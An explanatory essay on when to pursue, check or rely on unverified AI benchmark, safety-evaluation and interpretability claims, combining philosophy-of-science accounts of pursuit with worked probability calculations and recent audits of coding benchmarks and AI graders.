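# Unverified AI evaluation and interpretability results: when to follow them up, how to check them, and when to rely on them

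## What separates a lead from an established result?

Claims about what AI systems can do and how safe they are come largely from the companies that build them and from research teams reporting their own work. Such a claim is unverified until people outside the team have checked it and found that it holds. Unverified claims are still useful, because researchers need something to work on and cannot wait for certainty before they start. Problems arise when someone bases an argument or a product release on an unverified claim as though others had already confirmed it.

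A *lead* is a claim that people use to choose what to investigate next, without relying on it as true. An *established result* is a claim that has passed enough independent checks for people to reason from it or base decisions on it. A check is independent if the people doing it have no stake in the result and control what they report. The same claim can start as a lead and become an established result years later, once it has passed enough of these checks.

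### Three kinds of result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose a company reports that its new model answers 85% of 500 university-level chemistry questions correctly. That result applies to one model, one set of questions and one *harness*, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. The score supports the much broader claim that the model knows chemistry at university level only if the questions have *construct validity*, meaning that they measure the ability they are supposed to measure, and if the questions and their answers were not in the model's training data.

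A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or tends to. For example, testers might ask a model to break into practice computer networks. If the model fails every time, the developer might conclude that it would add little to the risk of cyberattacks. Developers usually publish such conclusions in a *system card*, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The model may have failed because it lacks the skill, but it may also have failed because the testers put too little effort into *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can.

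Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. A team might switch off a small group of a model's components, called a *circuit*, find that the model can no longer tell French from English, and report that the circuit distinguishes the two languages. The observation could be correct and the explanation still wrong, because the circuit might do something more general that the model needs in order to tell languages apart.

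In each example a narrow observation supports a broader conclusion, and an outsider may need to check both.

### Working on an idea and believing it

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued in the late 1970s that scientists take several attitudes to a theory, and that the rules for accepting one differ from the rules for pursuing one. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, explain that accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, so acceptance depends on whether the evidence supports it. Pursuing a theory means working on it: stating it more exactly, applying it to new cases, drawing out its consequences and testing them. None of this requires believing the theory. Analogies and rules of thumb can be good reasons to pursue a theory even if they would be poor reasons to accept it, and a field can pursue two incompatible theories at once. Duerr and Fischer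 don't think pursuit simply has a lower bar, because an idea must be promising to be worth pursuing, and a well-supported idea may leave nothing further to work out.

The standard example is the discovery that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers. According to Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, doctors in 1980 agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, often because of stress. A large body of research supported the acid theory, and treatments based on it worked reasonably well. In a well-known 1954 study, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer had also examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had little more than some promising observations to support the bacterial explanation. Their colleagues were slow to take an interest. According to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an article in the *Medical Journal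 of Australia*, the Gastroenterological Society of Australia declined an abstract of their preliminary findings in 100 patients, and the editor of *The Lancet* struggled to find reviewers who would agree that the full paper mattered.

Fleisher concludes that Marshall and Warren were rational to pursue the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, even though the evidence then favoured its rival. A doctor in 1980 who kept treating ulcers as an acid problem was also acting reasonably, because the doctor had to decide which theory to rely on, while the researchers were deciding which to investigate. Fleisher also discusses testability as a reason to pursue a theory. It is a strong reason because researchers learn something from a good test whatever the result, but it is very weak evidence that the theory is true, since most testable theories are false.

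*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reviewed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Philosophers have usually blamed Palmer's study for ending interest in the hypothesis and setting the field back by decades. Before that study, bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not repeat their findings. Meanwhile, surgeons had some success with cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Freedberg and Barron did find spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, and even pointed out that the staining method Palmer later used was unsuitable, but their study was small and inconclusive, and hardly anyone followed it up. This history suggests that researchers can neglect a good lead without anyone having refuted it. It doesn't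 affect Fleisher's point, which depends only on the state of the evidence when Marshall and Warren began.

Confusing the two attitudes also produces bad arguments. String theory, a proposed unified account of the physical forces, has no direct experimental support, and testing it would take energies far beyond what existing particle accelerators can reach. Critics have accused its supporters of abandoning the scientific method, while the philosopher Richard Dawid has defended them by proposing a wider conception of that method. Cabrera argues in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that both sides mistake reasons for working on the theory for reasons to believe it. This diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't fully excuse the string theorists, since by Dawid's own account many of them trust the theory much more than a lead deserves.

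### What a published claim vouches for

A theory that deserved pursuit but was false is a cleaner test than Marshall and Warren's, which turned out to be right and so can seem to have been justified by its success. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright, 2021) gives an example from physics.

Between 1907 and 1912 William Henry Bragg argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consist of material particles, each a positive and a negative particle bound together. He wrote in *Nature* that experimental proof for gamma rays was "almost surely" proof for X-rays too. The theory was false, and a 1912 experiment that diffracted X-rays through crystals ruled it out. The total evidence did not justify it either, since Bragg knew of scattering experiments by Charles Barkla that favoured the rival wave theory. Bragg also seems not to have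 believed it. In 1910 he told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that it was the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more". Yet his papers prompted years of useful research, and nobody thought he had misbehaved in publishing them.

More generally, Dang and Bright argue that scientists divide their labour, so different groups try different approaches and publish conclusions that cannot all be true. A rule that they publish only true conclusions would end this practice. Requiring conclusions to be justified by the total evidence has a similar problem, because that evidence includes the poor record of new findings on hard questions, and a researcher who takes the record seriously will often doubt her own result. Requiring researchers to believe what they publish would force those best informed about their field's reliability to forget what they know or deceive themselves, and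 Dang and Bright do not think a good system can demand that.

Under the proposed alternative, a conclusion is fit to publish if belief in it would be justified for someone whose only evidence was the properly conducted study and the earlier literature that the field expects authors to consult. This standard rules out fraud and sloppy work but still allows plenty of false conclusions.

The obvious objection is that many people expect published findings to be true and justified, as Dang and Bright acknowledged when writing for a general audience in Nautilus. Dethier (2022), in *Science, assertion, and the common ground*, illustrates the problem with an invented climate scientist called Edward, whose new method, taken alone, indicates that humans contribute less to global warming than researchers had thought. Edward and his colleagues know that thirty years of other work make an error in the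 method the likelier explanation. He also knows that media outlets hostile to climate science will seize on the paper, but he publishes the strong wording anyway. Dethier argues that this is wrong because researchers routinely set contested earlier evidence aside when they present a new result, and outsiders, unlike fellow experts, can't take that evidence into account, so they accept the conclusion at face value. Dethier thinks scientists should generally hedge more than they do.

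Buckwalter, in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, goes further and holds that authors should believe their central claims. An author with doubts can publish a weaker claim that she does believe, such as that one experiment supports a theory. Public trust in research depends on this sincerity. He reads Bragg's hedges and letter to Sommerfeld as signs that Bragg recognised the rule.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Dang and Bright accept that careful hedging could satisfy the stricter rules, and Dethier accepts that a claim can merit further work without being true or believed. On every view, publication alone means much the same thing to an outside reader, that a claim has been put forward for testing.

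Dang and Bright limit their argument to claims that scientists address to other scientists, and they hold claims addressed to policy-makers to a different standard. Their argument covers a paper on a newly found circuit, but not a developer's claim in a system card that a model is safe enough to release, because regulators and customers are among the card's intended readers. A developer therefore cannot defend a mistaken safety claim by arguing that bold conjectures help science.

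### Kinds of check

*Reproduction* means obtaining the same result from the same data, model and code. It can reveal arithmetic slips, software faults and steps the original team forgot to report. It cannot reveal a fault in the method, because it uses the same method. Anyone who had re-examined Palmer's slides would probably have seen no bacteria either, since the stain was unsuited to showing them.

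*Replication* tests the same claim again with new data, a new implementation or another model. A success shows that the finding did not depend on an accident of the original study, although a replication that repeats the original's bad assumption can succeed for the wrong reason. Failures are harder to interpret. Bragg and Barkla reached opposite conclusions about X-rays partly because Bragg used higher-energy ones, which behaved more like particles in his experiments. Physicists learned something from the mismatch that neither man had set out to study. A failed replication can also give good reason to reject one version of an idea but not the broader idea. When later researchers could not repeat Edward Rosenow's early experiments, which had implicated streptococci in ulcers, they had good reason to reject streptococci as the cause but much less reason to rule out other bacteria.

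In a *robustness check*, the analyst keeps the same data and varies choices that a reasonable person could have made differently. Dethier mentions climate researchers who must give a hypothesis a starting probability before weighing new evidence, and who show that their conclusion holds across a range of starting values. A benchmark equivalent would be rewording the prompts or changing how the scorer treats partly correct answers. If the conclusion changes, it depended on a choice that nobody had defended. Even if it holds, it may still rest on an error common to all the variants, such as a wrong answer key.

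An *audit* examines the records behind a result, including the questions, transcripts, logs and any tests that the team ran but left out. It is the best way to discover selective reporting. A clean audit shows that the team did what it said, as far as the auditors could tell from the records they saw. Testing whether the finding would hold for another model requires replication.

The original team can and should run these checks on its own work. Doing so makes the claim a better lead, but the checks are still not independent.

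### Why a claim remains unverified

A result can be unverified for several reasons, which call for different responses. Often nobody has tried to check it, so the lack of a refutation is no evidence either way, and somebody needs to do the check. In other cases somebody has tried, but the check was inconclusive. It may have been too small, as Freedberg and Barron's study was, or it may have used a different model, so the checkers cannot tell whether the difference in results comes from the model or from a flaw in the original claim. A better-designed check might help in these cases, but repeating the same design probably would not.

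Sometimes whoever has the evidence for a result does not share it. A developer may keep its test questions secret so that future models cannot train on them, or withhold details of a dangerous capability from people who might misuse it. These can be good reasons, but without some form of access, an outsider still cannot tell a careful evaluation from a careless one, however much effort they put in.

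The last situation can be permanent. If a company withdraws or alters the model on which a team made its finding, and nobody outside the company has kept a copy, exact reproduction becomes impossible. Researchers can try the experiment on a successor, but that tests whether the finding generalises. If it doesn't, the original claim is still neither confirmed nor refuted.

### Three uses of a claim

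How much checking a claim needs depends on how it will be used. Suppose the developer's conclusion about the model that failed to break into the practice networks is wrong, and the model would have succeeded with better tools.

A second team might use the claim to decide what to research, and rerun the evaluation with a stronger harness. If the claim is wrong, the team loses only the effort of the rerun, which will expose the error. A lead therefore needs only enough support to make investigating it worthwhile. That depends on how much work the investigation would take and what it would likely yield, as well as how likely the claim is to be true.

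Another researcher might use the claim as a *premise* in an argument that models of this size pose no serious threat to computer networks. The error then spreads unnoticed, because people who take a claim as given have stopped testing it. The risk of error also grows with each added premise. If an argument needs five independent premises, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is only about 59%.

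Finally, the developer might use the claim to *justify a decision* and release the model. If it publishes the model's files, it may be unable to recall them, whereas a researcher can retract a paper. The people whose networks suffer will have had no say in how much evidence was enough. The claim must also hold outside the laboratory, on real networks and with whatever tools attackers use, which is more than the premise required. This use generally needs the most evidence, but a low-stakes decision that is easy to reverse, such as a short delay to run more tests, can reasonably rest on a lead.

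## When is an unverified result worth following up?

Researchers have more leads than they can investigate. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice among them as a problem of economy. "Proposals for hypotheses inundate us in an overwhelming flood", he wrote, and testing any one of them takes time, energy and money that could go into other ideas. Peirce thought economy overrode every other consideration. *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) doesn't go that far, but it turns his idea into a simple model.

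### Gain against cost

In this model, work on an idea ends when researchers accept the idea, reject it or give up undecided. Each ending has some value for knowledge and some practical cost. To find the expected gain, one multiplies the value of each ending by its probability and adds up the results. The expected cost comes from the same sum with costs in place of values. Then:

worth of pursuit = expected gain in knowledge − expected practical cost

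Researchers also learn something when they reject an idea, so an implausible idea can be worth pursuing if they could rule it out with little effort. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, describes the extreme case, a "no-lose" experiment that teaches researchers a lot whatever the outcome. Before physicists found the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, they did not all expect it to exist, but they largely agreed that ruling it out would also advance the field. Some checks of AI results come close to this, such as removing every benchmark question that might have leaked into a model's training data and running the model again. An unchanged score makes the claimed ability more credible, and a sharp drop exposes a fault in the original test.

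The effort needed to check a result can also depend on the outcome. One working demonstration may be enough to confirm that a model can do a task, but rejecting the claim takes a long and thorough attempt to elicit the ability.

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues built the model to explain when scientists should follow up ideas that come from deep learning systems. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A prediction can justify laboratory work because it fits what biologists already know about proteins, or because it suggests a mechanism worth knowing about. AlphaFold also saves time, since it produces in seconds a structure that might take weeks or months to find by experiment. Saving time can change which ideas scientists should pursue first. Suppose they have a hundred ideas that would each take the same time to pursue, and one is more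 promising than the rest. If a new tool makes the other ninety-nine much faster to pursue, the scientists may do better to start with those, even though each is less promising.

The same attractions can mislead researchers. AlphaFold sometimes predicts a stable shape for part of a protein that has none, which can lead biologists to run pointless experiments. Researchers may also follow up poor ideas just because a new tool makes it easy. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues give another example from AI research, where developers put a lot of work into raising scores on benchmarks whose connection to the ability in question is uncertain, so researchers may learn very little from the higher scores.

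In their "virtue-economic" account, Duerr and Fischer instead compare the virtues an idea could turn out to have with what it takes to pursue it. The virtues include accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to unify separate phenomena. Pursuing an idea mainly takes mental effort, and it takes less when the idea is simple or resembles something researchers already understand. Duerr and Fischer want a competent, impartial evaluator to weigh the virtues by judgement rather than calculation, and to adjust the weights until they fit her verdicts on admired cases such as general relativity. Two good evaluators may still disagree. This account suits a broad theory of how neural networks work better than a benchmark score, which explains very little even when it is correct. For a single result, time and money are easier to estimate.

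### Judging a pursuit by its norms

In *Sins of Inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2021) judge a scientific pursuit by whether it is open to criticism rather than by its benefits. Their "apokritic" model treats a pursuit as a practice of asking and answering questions, with norms for both. Critics have grounds to object when researchers break those norms. According to Fischer, the model consists of obligations and prohibitions that depend on the merits and defects of the research question and on what the researchers can do.

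Suppose a team wants to know how a model behaves without its safeguards, but can use it only through a public service that keeps them on. A critic can object that the team has no way to answer its question, and she can do so without estimating how valuable the answer would be.

Duerr and Fischer reply that most projects have drawbacks, as do the projects they compete with. Researchers can't use a list of obligations and prohibitions to weigh one flaw against another. Duerr and Fischer also think capability is a matter of resources, because researchers who lack a skill can ask what it would take to acquire it.

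Their reply is convincing for choices between two decent projects, which somebody has to weigh against each other. Norms are more useful earlier, for throwing out projects that could not answer their question with any resources available to the team. The economic model would also rule out such projects, since their chance of ending in acceptance or rejection is close to zero, but a reviewer can usually spot the broken norm faster than she can do the calculation.

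### How likely is a positive result to be true?

The expected gain from following up a claim depends on how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a team reports that a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can detect when the model is making up an answer. Suppose one in ten ideas of this kind works. A typical study reports success 50% of the time when the idea works (this is the study's *power*) and 30% of the time when it doesn't, either by chance or because the team's choices made the result look better.

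Out of 1,000 such ideas, 100 work, and studies report success for 50 of them. The other 900 don't work, but studies report success for 270 of those. Readers therefore see 320 positive reports, of which 50 are true, or about 16%. This figure is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the probability that a reported positive result is true. In general:

PPV = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

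The prior is how probable the claim was before anyone did the study. Here the study raised the claim's probability only from 10% to 16%.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this reasoning to medicine. He expressed the prior as odds, *R*, the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests. With power 1 − β and false-positive rate α, the formula becomes:

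PPV = (1 − β)*R* ÷ ((1 − β)*R* + α)

A positive result is therefore more likely to be true than false only if (1 − β)*R* is greater than α. Researchers usually set α at 5%, well below the 30% false-positive rate in the example. Ioannidis accounts for such gaps with a bias term, *u*, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers present as positive anyway, for instance because they changed the definition of success afterwards or left out unfavourable analyses. Bias raises the false-positive rate to α + *u*(1 − α), so a rate of 30% implies a *u* of about 26%. Bias also turns some missed true effects into positive reports, and the 50% power in the example already includes these.

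Ioannidis estimates that a positive result from a good randomised trial is about 85% likely to be true if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand. In searches through thousands of genes for the few that matter, the figure can be as low as 0.1%. A search through thousands of a network's internal features for the few that track some behaviour starts from similarly poor odds, unless the researchers have a reason to look at particular ones.

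### When a check pays

A claim that is only 16% likely to be true may well be worth checking, even though it shouldn't be believed yet. Suppose a second team needs a way to detect made-up answers, and a working probe would save it 100 days of building something else. The team could test the probe on its own model in five days, with an 80% chance of confirming that it works if it does. The expected saving is 0.16 × 0.8 × 100, or 12.8 days, which is more than twice the five days the test takes. The test is worth running as long as the probability that the probe works is above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 6.25%.

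This calculation leaves out the risk that a useless probe passes the check. If 5% of useless probes pass, the team has about a 4% chance of adopting one. If that mistake would waste 100 days, the expected loss is about four days, and the check still saves about three days on average.

Before the check, the odds that the probe works are 50 to 270. A working probe is 16 times as likely to pass as a useless one (80% against 5%), so a pass raises the odds to 800 to 270, a probability of about 75%. A second pass multiplies the odds by 16 again and raises the probability to about 98%. If the probe fails the first check, the probability drops to about 4%, and repeating the same check would no longer be worthwhile.

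Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated how likely a hypothesis is to be true when many teams test it and some get positive results. They assumed unbiased, independent studies. With one true hypothesis for every ten false ones and 80% power, a hypothesis that at least three of ten studies support is about 90% likely to be true. If readers know only that at least one of the ten was positive, the figure is about 20%. To reach 70%, three positive studies are enough out of ten, but six are needed out of fifty. Someone who reads about three positive studies therefore can't judge how strongly they support the hypothesis without knowing how many teams tested it.

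### Checks that share an error

The rise from 16% to 98% depends on the checks having independent errors, meaning that an error in one check doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Suppose the probe responds only to answer length, and the made-up answers in the original test data were longer than the true ones. If the second team's data have the same flaw, the probe will pass again, however carefully the team runs the test.

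Suppose one in five of the useless probes in this position succeeded because of a flaw that every check shares. Those probes will always pass, and the others will still pass 5% of the time.

| Probability that the probe works | Independent errors | Shared flaw in one in five useless probes |
|---|---|---|
| After the original report | 16% | 16% |
| After one passed check | 75% | 38% |
| After two passed checks | 98% | 37% |

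With the shared flaw, passing the second check doesn't raise the probability that the probe works, because most of the useless probes that pass the first check have the flaw and so pass the second too. Even if the probe passed an unlimited number of these checks, and the checks never failed a working probe, the probability would be 48%.

More data doesn't solve this problem either. Even without chance errors, bias limits a study's PPV to 1 − *u*/(*R* + *u*) (Ioannidis 2007, a reply to critics also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*). For the original probe study, that limit is about 30%.

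A reproduction is more likely to share the original study's errors than a replication with new data and code. Moonesinghe and colleagues say that replication raises confidence only if researchers also report failed replications.

### Ranking leads

*Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert et al., 2023) addresses the same choice for researchers who want to repeat earlier studies. It defines a claim's *replication value* as the greatest benefit one could expect from replicating it, which depends on how valuable it would be to be certain about the claim and how uncertain the claim is now. Replication value is therefore low for an important claim that is already secure, and for a doubtful claim that nobody would use. The paper presents this as a theoretical foundation rather than a set of guidelines, so anyone using it still has to estimate both quantities.

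Citation counts are one possible sign of importance. *Choosing the Target Study*, a handbook chapter from the reproducible-research group FORRT, notes that many citations can show that other studies build on a finding or criticise it. But researchers may also cite a study as a bad example, or because others failed to replicate it. A more informative measure for an AI result would be the number of products, policies and research projects that would have to change if the result were false.

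A lead ranks higher if a quick test would settle it, because following it up takes less work and is less likely to end without an answer. It also ranks higher if it makes a specific prediction, because a successful test is then more informative. If a team claims only that its probe catches "many" made-up answers, almost any result could fit the claim. But if the team predicts that the probe will catch 80% of them on medical questions and none on arithmetic, luck is unlikely to produce that pattern.

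A result is also more worth following up if it comes with a specific mechanism, because other researchers can then run a different kind of test that is less likely to share the original's errors. For example, if a team says that a model represents its own uncertainty in a particular layer, others can alter that layer and see whether the model's answers change. The mechanism is only weak evidence for the result, because it is easy to think of a mechanism for a false result.

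Readers should assume a higher false-positive rate when a team doesn't disclose its choices, such as how many prompts, layers and cut-off scores it tried. Ioannidis warned in 2005 about fields whose analytical methods are still experimental and whose researchers report only their "best" results, giving artificial intelligence as an example. He also warned that financial interests, commitment to a theory and the need for promotion can bias researchers.

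These doubts lower a claim's priority for someone looking for a tool, but raise it for someone who already relies on the claim. Suppose the second team has assumed that the probe works and is about to spend 100 days on work that will be useless if it doesn't. There is an 84% chance that the probe doesn't work, and the five-day check would expose a useless probe 95% of the time. The expected saving is about 80 days, compared with 12.5 for the team that was only looking for a shortcut. There is also about a 3% chance that the check would make the team abandon a probe that works. A company's flattering claim about its own product can therefore be a poor basis for new work and still be one of the first claims to check, especially if missing a danger would do more harm than raising a false alarm.

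Ranking leads by expected gain minus checking time can also go wrong when a team has more leads than it has time to check. A lead might take 20 days to check and have an expected gain of 30 days. Its net gain is 10 days, compared with 7.5 for the probe, but in those 20 days the team could check four leads like the probe, with a combined expected gain of 50 days. The team should therefore compare leads by expected gain per day of checking. Fischer adds that researchers should consider the whole experimental facility as well as the single question, because one facility usually serves several questions. In AI research, a harness that takes a month to build may not be worth building to check one benchmark score, but may be well worth building to check twenty.

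### If the inputs are guesses

Every number in the probe example is an assumption, and critics have objected to the assumptions in the medical version too. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed with Ioannidis that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but they called his proof partly circular because his model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis replied that he had also given equations without bias, and that even without bias, most findings outside large randomised studies would probably have a PPV below 50%.

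*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out another limitation of the model, which treats every hypothesis as simply true or false. Many AI results are matters of degree. For example, a probe might detect 60% of made-up answers, and whether that counts as working depends on what someone needs it for.

Rough estimates can still settle a decision if it doesn't depend on their being exact. In the probe example, the check would still be worthwhile if the saving were just over 40 days instead of 100, if the check took 12 days instead of 5, or if the prior were about 4% instead of 10%. Several errors together could change the decision, though. If the saving were halved and the check took twice as long, it would no longer be worthwhile. Estimates this rough can separate a promising lead from a hopeless one, but they are too imprecise to choose between expected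 gains of 12 and 14 days.

*What Should We Do in Science?* discusses a deeper problem that the philosopher Jamie Shaw raises, drawing on Paul Feyerabend. Researchers judge an idea's promise by what they know now, but a successful idea may overturn that knowledge. Galileo's contemporaries could easily have dismissed his work as unpromising because it conflicted with much of what they accepted. The essay replies that researchers don't need to predict what they will find. Nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but people can still judge whether the planned experiments are good enough to answer the question. This reply works well for a five-day check of a definite claim, but it is less convincing for a new research programme, where part of the work is finding out which questions to ask.

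### Striking leads and dull ones

Even with sensible estimates, researchers may still crowd into whatever is most exciting. General relativity flourished for about a decade after 1915, then stagnated for about thirty years until physicists returned to it in the 1950s. Duerr and Fischer cite this history to argue against Laudan's proposal that scientists should pursue whichever research tradition is solving problems fastest. A field may progress slowly only because most scientists are working on something more fashionable, so slow progress is only weak evidence that it lacks promise.

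Individual results are also less reliable when many teams work on the same question. At least one team is more likely to get a false positive, and each has a reason to publish its most impressive result before the others do. Ioannidis adds that an unusually large effect may be a sign of bias. Teams that pick striking results to follow up will therefore pick many false ones.

The economic account doesn't favour a lead just because it is striking, and it gives teams a reason to avoid leads that others are already checking. If another team is already running the five-day check on the probe, a second check would save time only if the probe works and the first check misses it. That reduces the expected saving from 12.5 days to 2.5, which is less than the five days the check takes. Checking an equally promising claim that nobody else is checking would still save an expected 12.5 days. Once the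 first check has succeeded, a second may be worth running as confirmation.

A team that does a dull check may get little of the benefit. Suppose it takes 20 days to check and correct a benchmark's answer key, and the corrected key would save ten other teams a week each. The work is worth doing for the field as a whole, but each team does better to wait for another to do it. A funder that counts the savings to all ten teams has good reason to pay for the check.

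## How are benchmark and evaluation results checked, and how do they fare?

Besides correcting the answer key, someone checking a benchmark score has to establish exactly what is being claimed, rerun the test, estimate how much luck could have affected the score, and ask whether the test measures the ability it is named for. The early steps usually take less work and can make the later ones unnecessary; for example, there is no need to calculate error bars if the answer key is wrong.

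### Fixing the claim

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety evaluations the way scientists read each other's experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Some evaluators make this easy by stating the scope of their work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It set out to assess whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It said it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends). Citing this evaluation as proof that the model is safe would therefore go beyond what METR tested.

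The checker also needs to know what was tested. *Transect* (2026), a paper on recording long evaluations, distinguishes the *model*, a fixed set of network weights, from the *agent*, which is the model with tools and an environment to act in, and the *system*, which also includes monitors and filters. A refusal may come from any of these. METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and a result for one version may not hold for the other.

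Some measures are easy to misread even when the evaluator defines them exactly. One example is METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time that humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take humans ten hours, so the figure doesn't mean that people can trust the model with ten-hour jobs. It also doesn't mean that the model can work for ten hours.

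### Inspecting the items and the grader

The most detailed recent audits concern SWE-bench, a family of programming tests. For each problem in the original version, the model receives a description of a fault in an open-source Python project, along with the unfixed code. It writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it, and the fix must pass all of them, including tests that check whether the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which AI developers then widely used to report progress.

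In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work beyond what was described. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three. A further 5.1% had other defects.

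OpenAI's audit found faults in about 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it examined, or 59.4%. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only problems that a model often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum. Examining failed problems is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but tests that accept bad work would mostly be among the problems the model passed. Even the minimum matters a lot for the best models, which had already reached 80.9%, because a model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%.

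OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who read the agents' findings judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

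This is OpenAI's own estimate, and no outside group has checked it. It could be too low, since the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged. It could also be too high if the engineers expected to find faults in those tasks. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the engineers would have tested for both problems.

A rough second estimate comes from a reader's comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The reader reported auditing the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is closer to OpenAI's estimate than it looks, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lax, and those are solvable. They made up 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Without them, OpenAI's figures fall to roughly 23% and 25%. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues (2026), introducing their paper *Emerging Trends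 in AI Agent Evaluation*, note that conflicting results can help evaluators discover vague definitions, and the definition of "broken" seems to have been vague here.

Tests that specialists write from scratch can also contain faulty items. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026, it published a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

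These audits show that a well-known benchmark can pass one expert review and still contain many bad items. They can't tell us how often benchmarks in general have serious faults, because auditors tend to choose tests that they already suspect or that matter enough to justify the expense.

Where no program can mark the answers, developers often use another AI model as the grader. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) offers developers advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests, and one of its main recommendations, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, is to validate AI graders against human experts. The following invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless answers. The measured rate is then:

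0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

This is more than three times the true rate, even though the grader is right about 95% of the time. If experts mark a sample of the same answers, the developer can estimate both of the grader's error rates and correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The estimated true rate here is (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 2%. This correction depends on knowing the false-alarm rate accurately. If that rate were 6% rather than 5%, the same measurement would imply a true rate below 1%.

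### Rerunning the test and counting the luck

Most models give somewhat different answers each time they run, so a single run may score well by luck. *AI Agents That Matter*, an earlier Princeton study, ran each agent five times on 164 programming problems and reported the average accuracy and cost. It found that simple methods could beat complicated agents while costing much less. Reruns are becoming harder for outsiders to afford. Chen and colleagues mention a cybersecurity benchmark, ExploitBench, on which testing several of the agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits.

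Luck also enters through the choice of questions. Suppose one model scores 80% on a 500-item benchmark and another scores 82%. The *standard error* measures how much a score would typically vary if the benchmark's authors had drawn a different 500 items of the same kind. For a score *p* on *n* items it is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points for the first model and 1.7 for the second. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points, so the two-point gap would be about 0.8 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 42% of the time. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors, and a two-point gap would need about 3,100 items to reach that.

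But the two models normally answer the same 500 items, and a checker can use this. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. If *b* is the number of items that only the first model got right and *c* the number that only the second got right, the standard error of the difference becomes:

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

In every row of this table the scores are 80% and 82%:

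| Only the first model right | Only the second model right | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 82 | 2.5 points | 0.8 |
| 30 | 40 | 1.7 points | 1.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.1 points | 1.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.9 points | 2.2 |

The top row would apply if questions that were hard for one model were no harder than average for the other. In practice, models tend to do badly on the same questions, so the lower rows are more realistic and pairing usually makes the comparison more precise. A reader can do this calculation only if the developer publishes the result for each question, rather than just two percentages in a system card.

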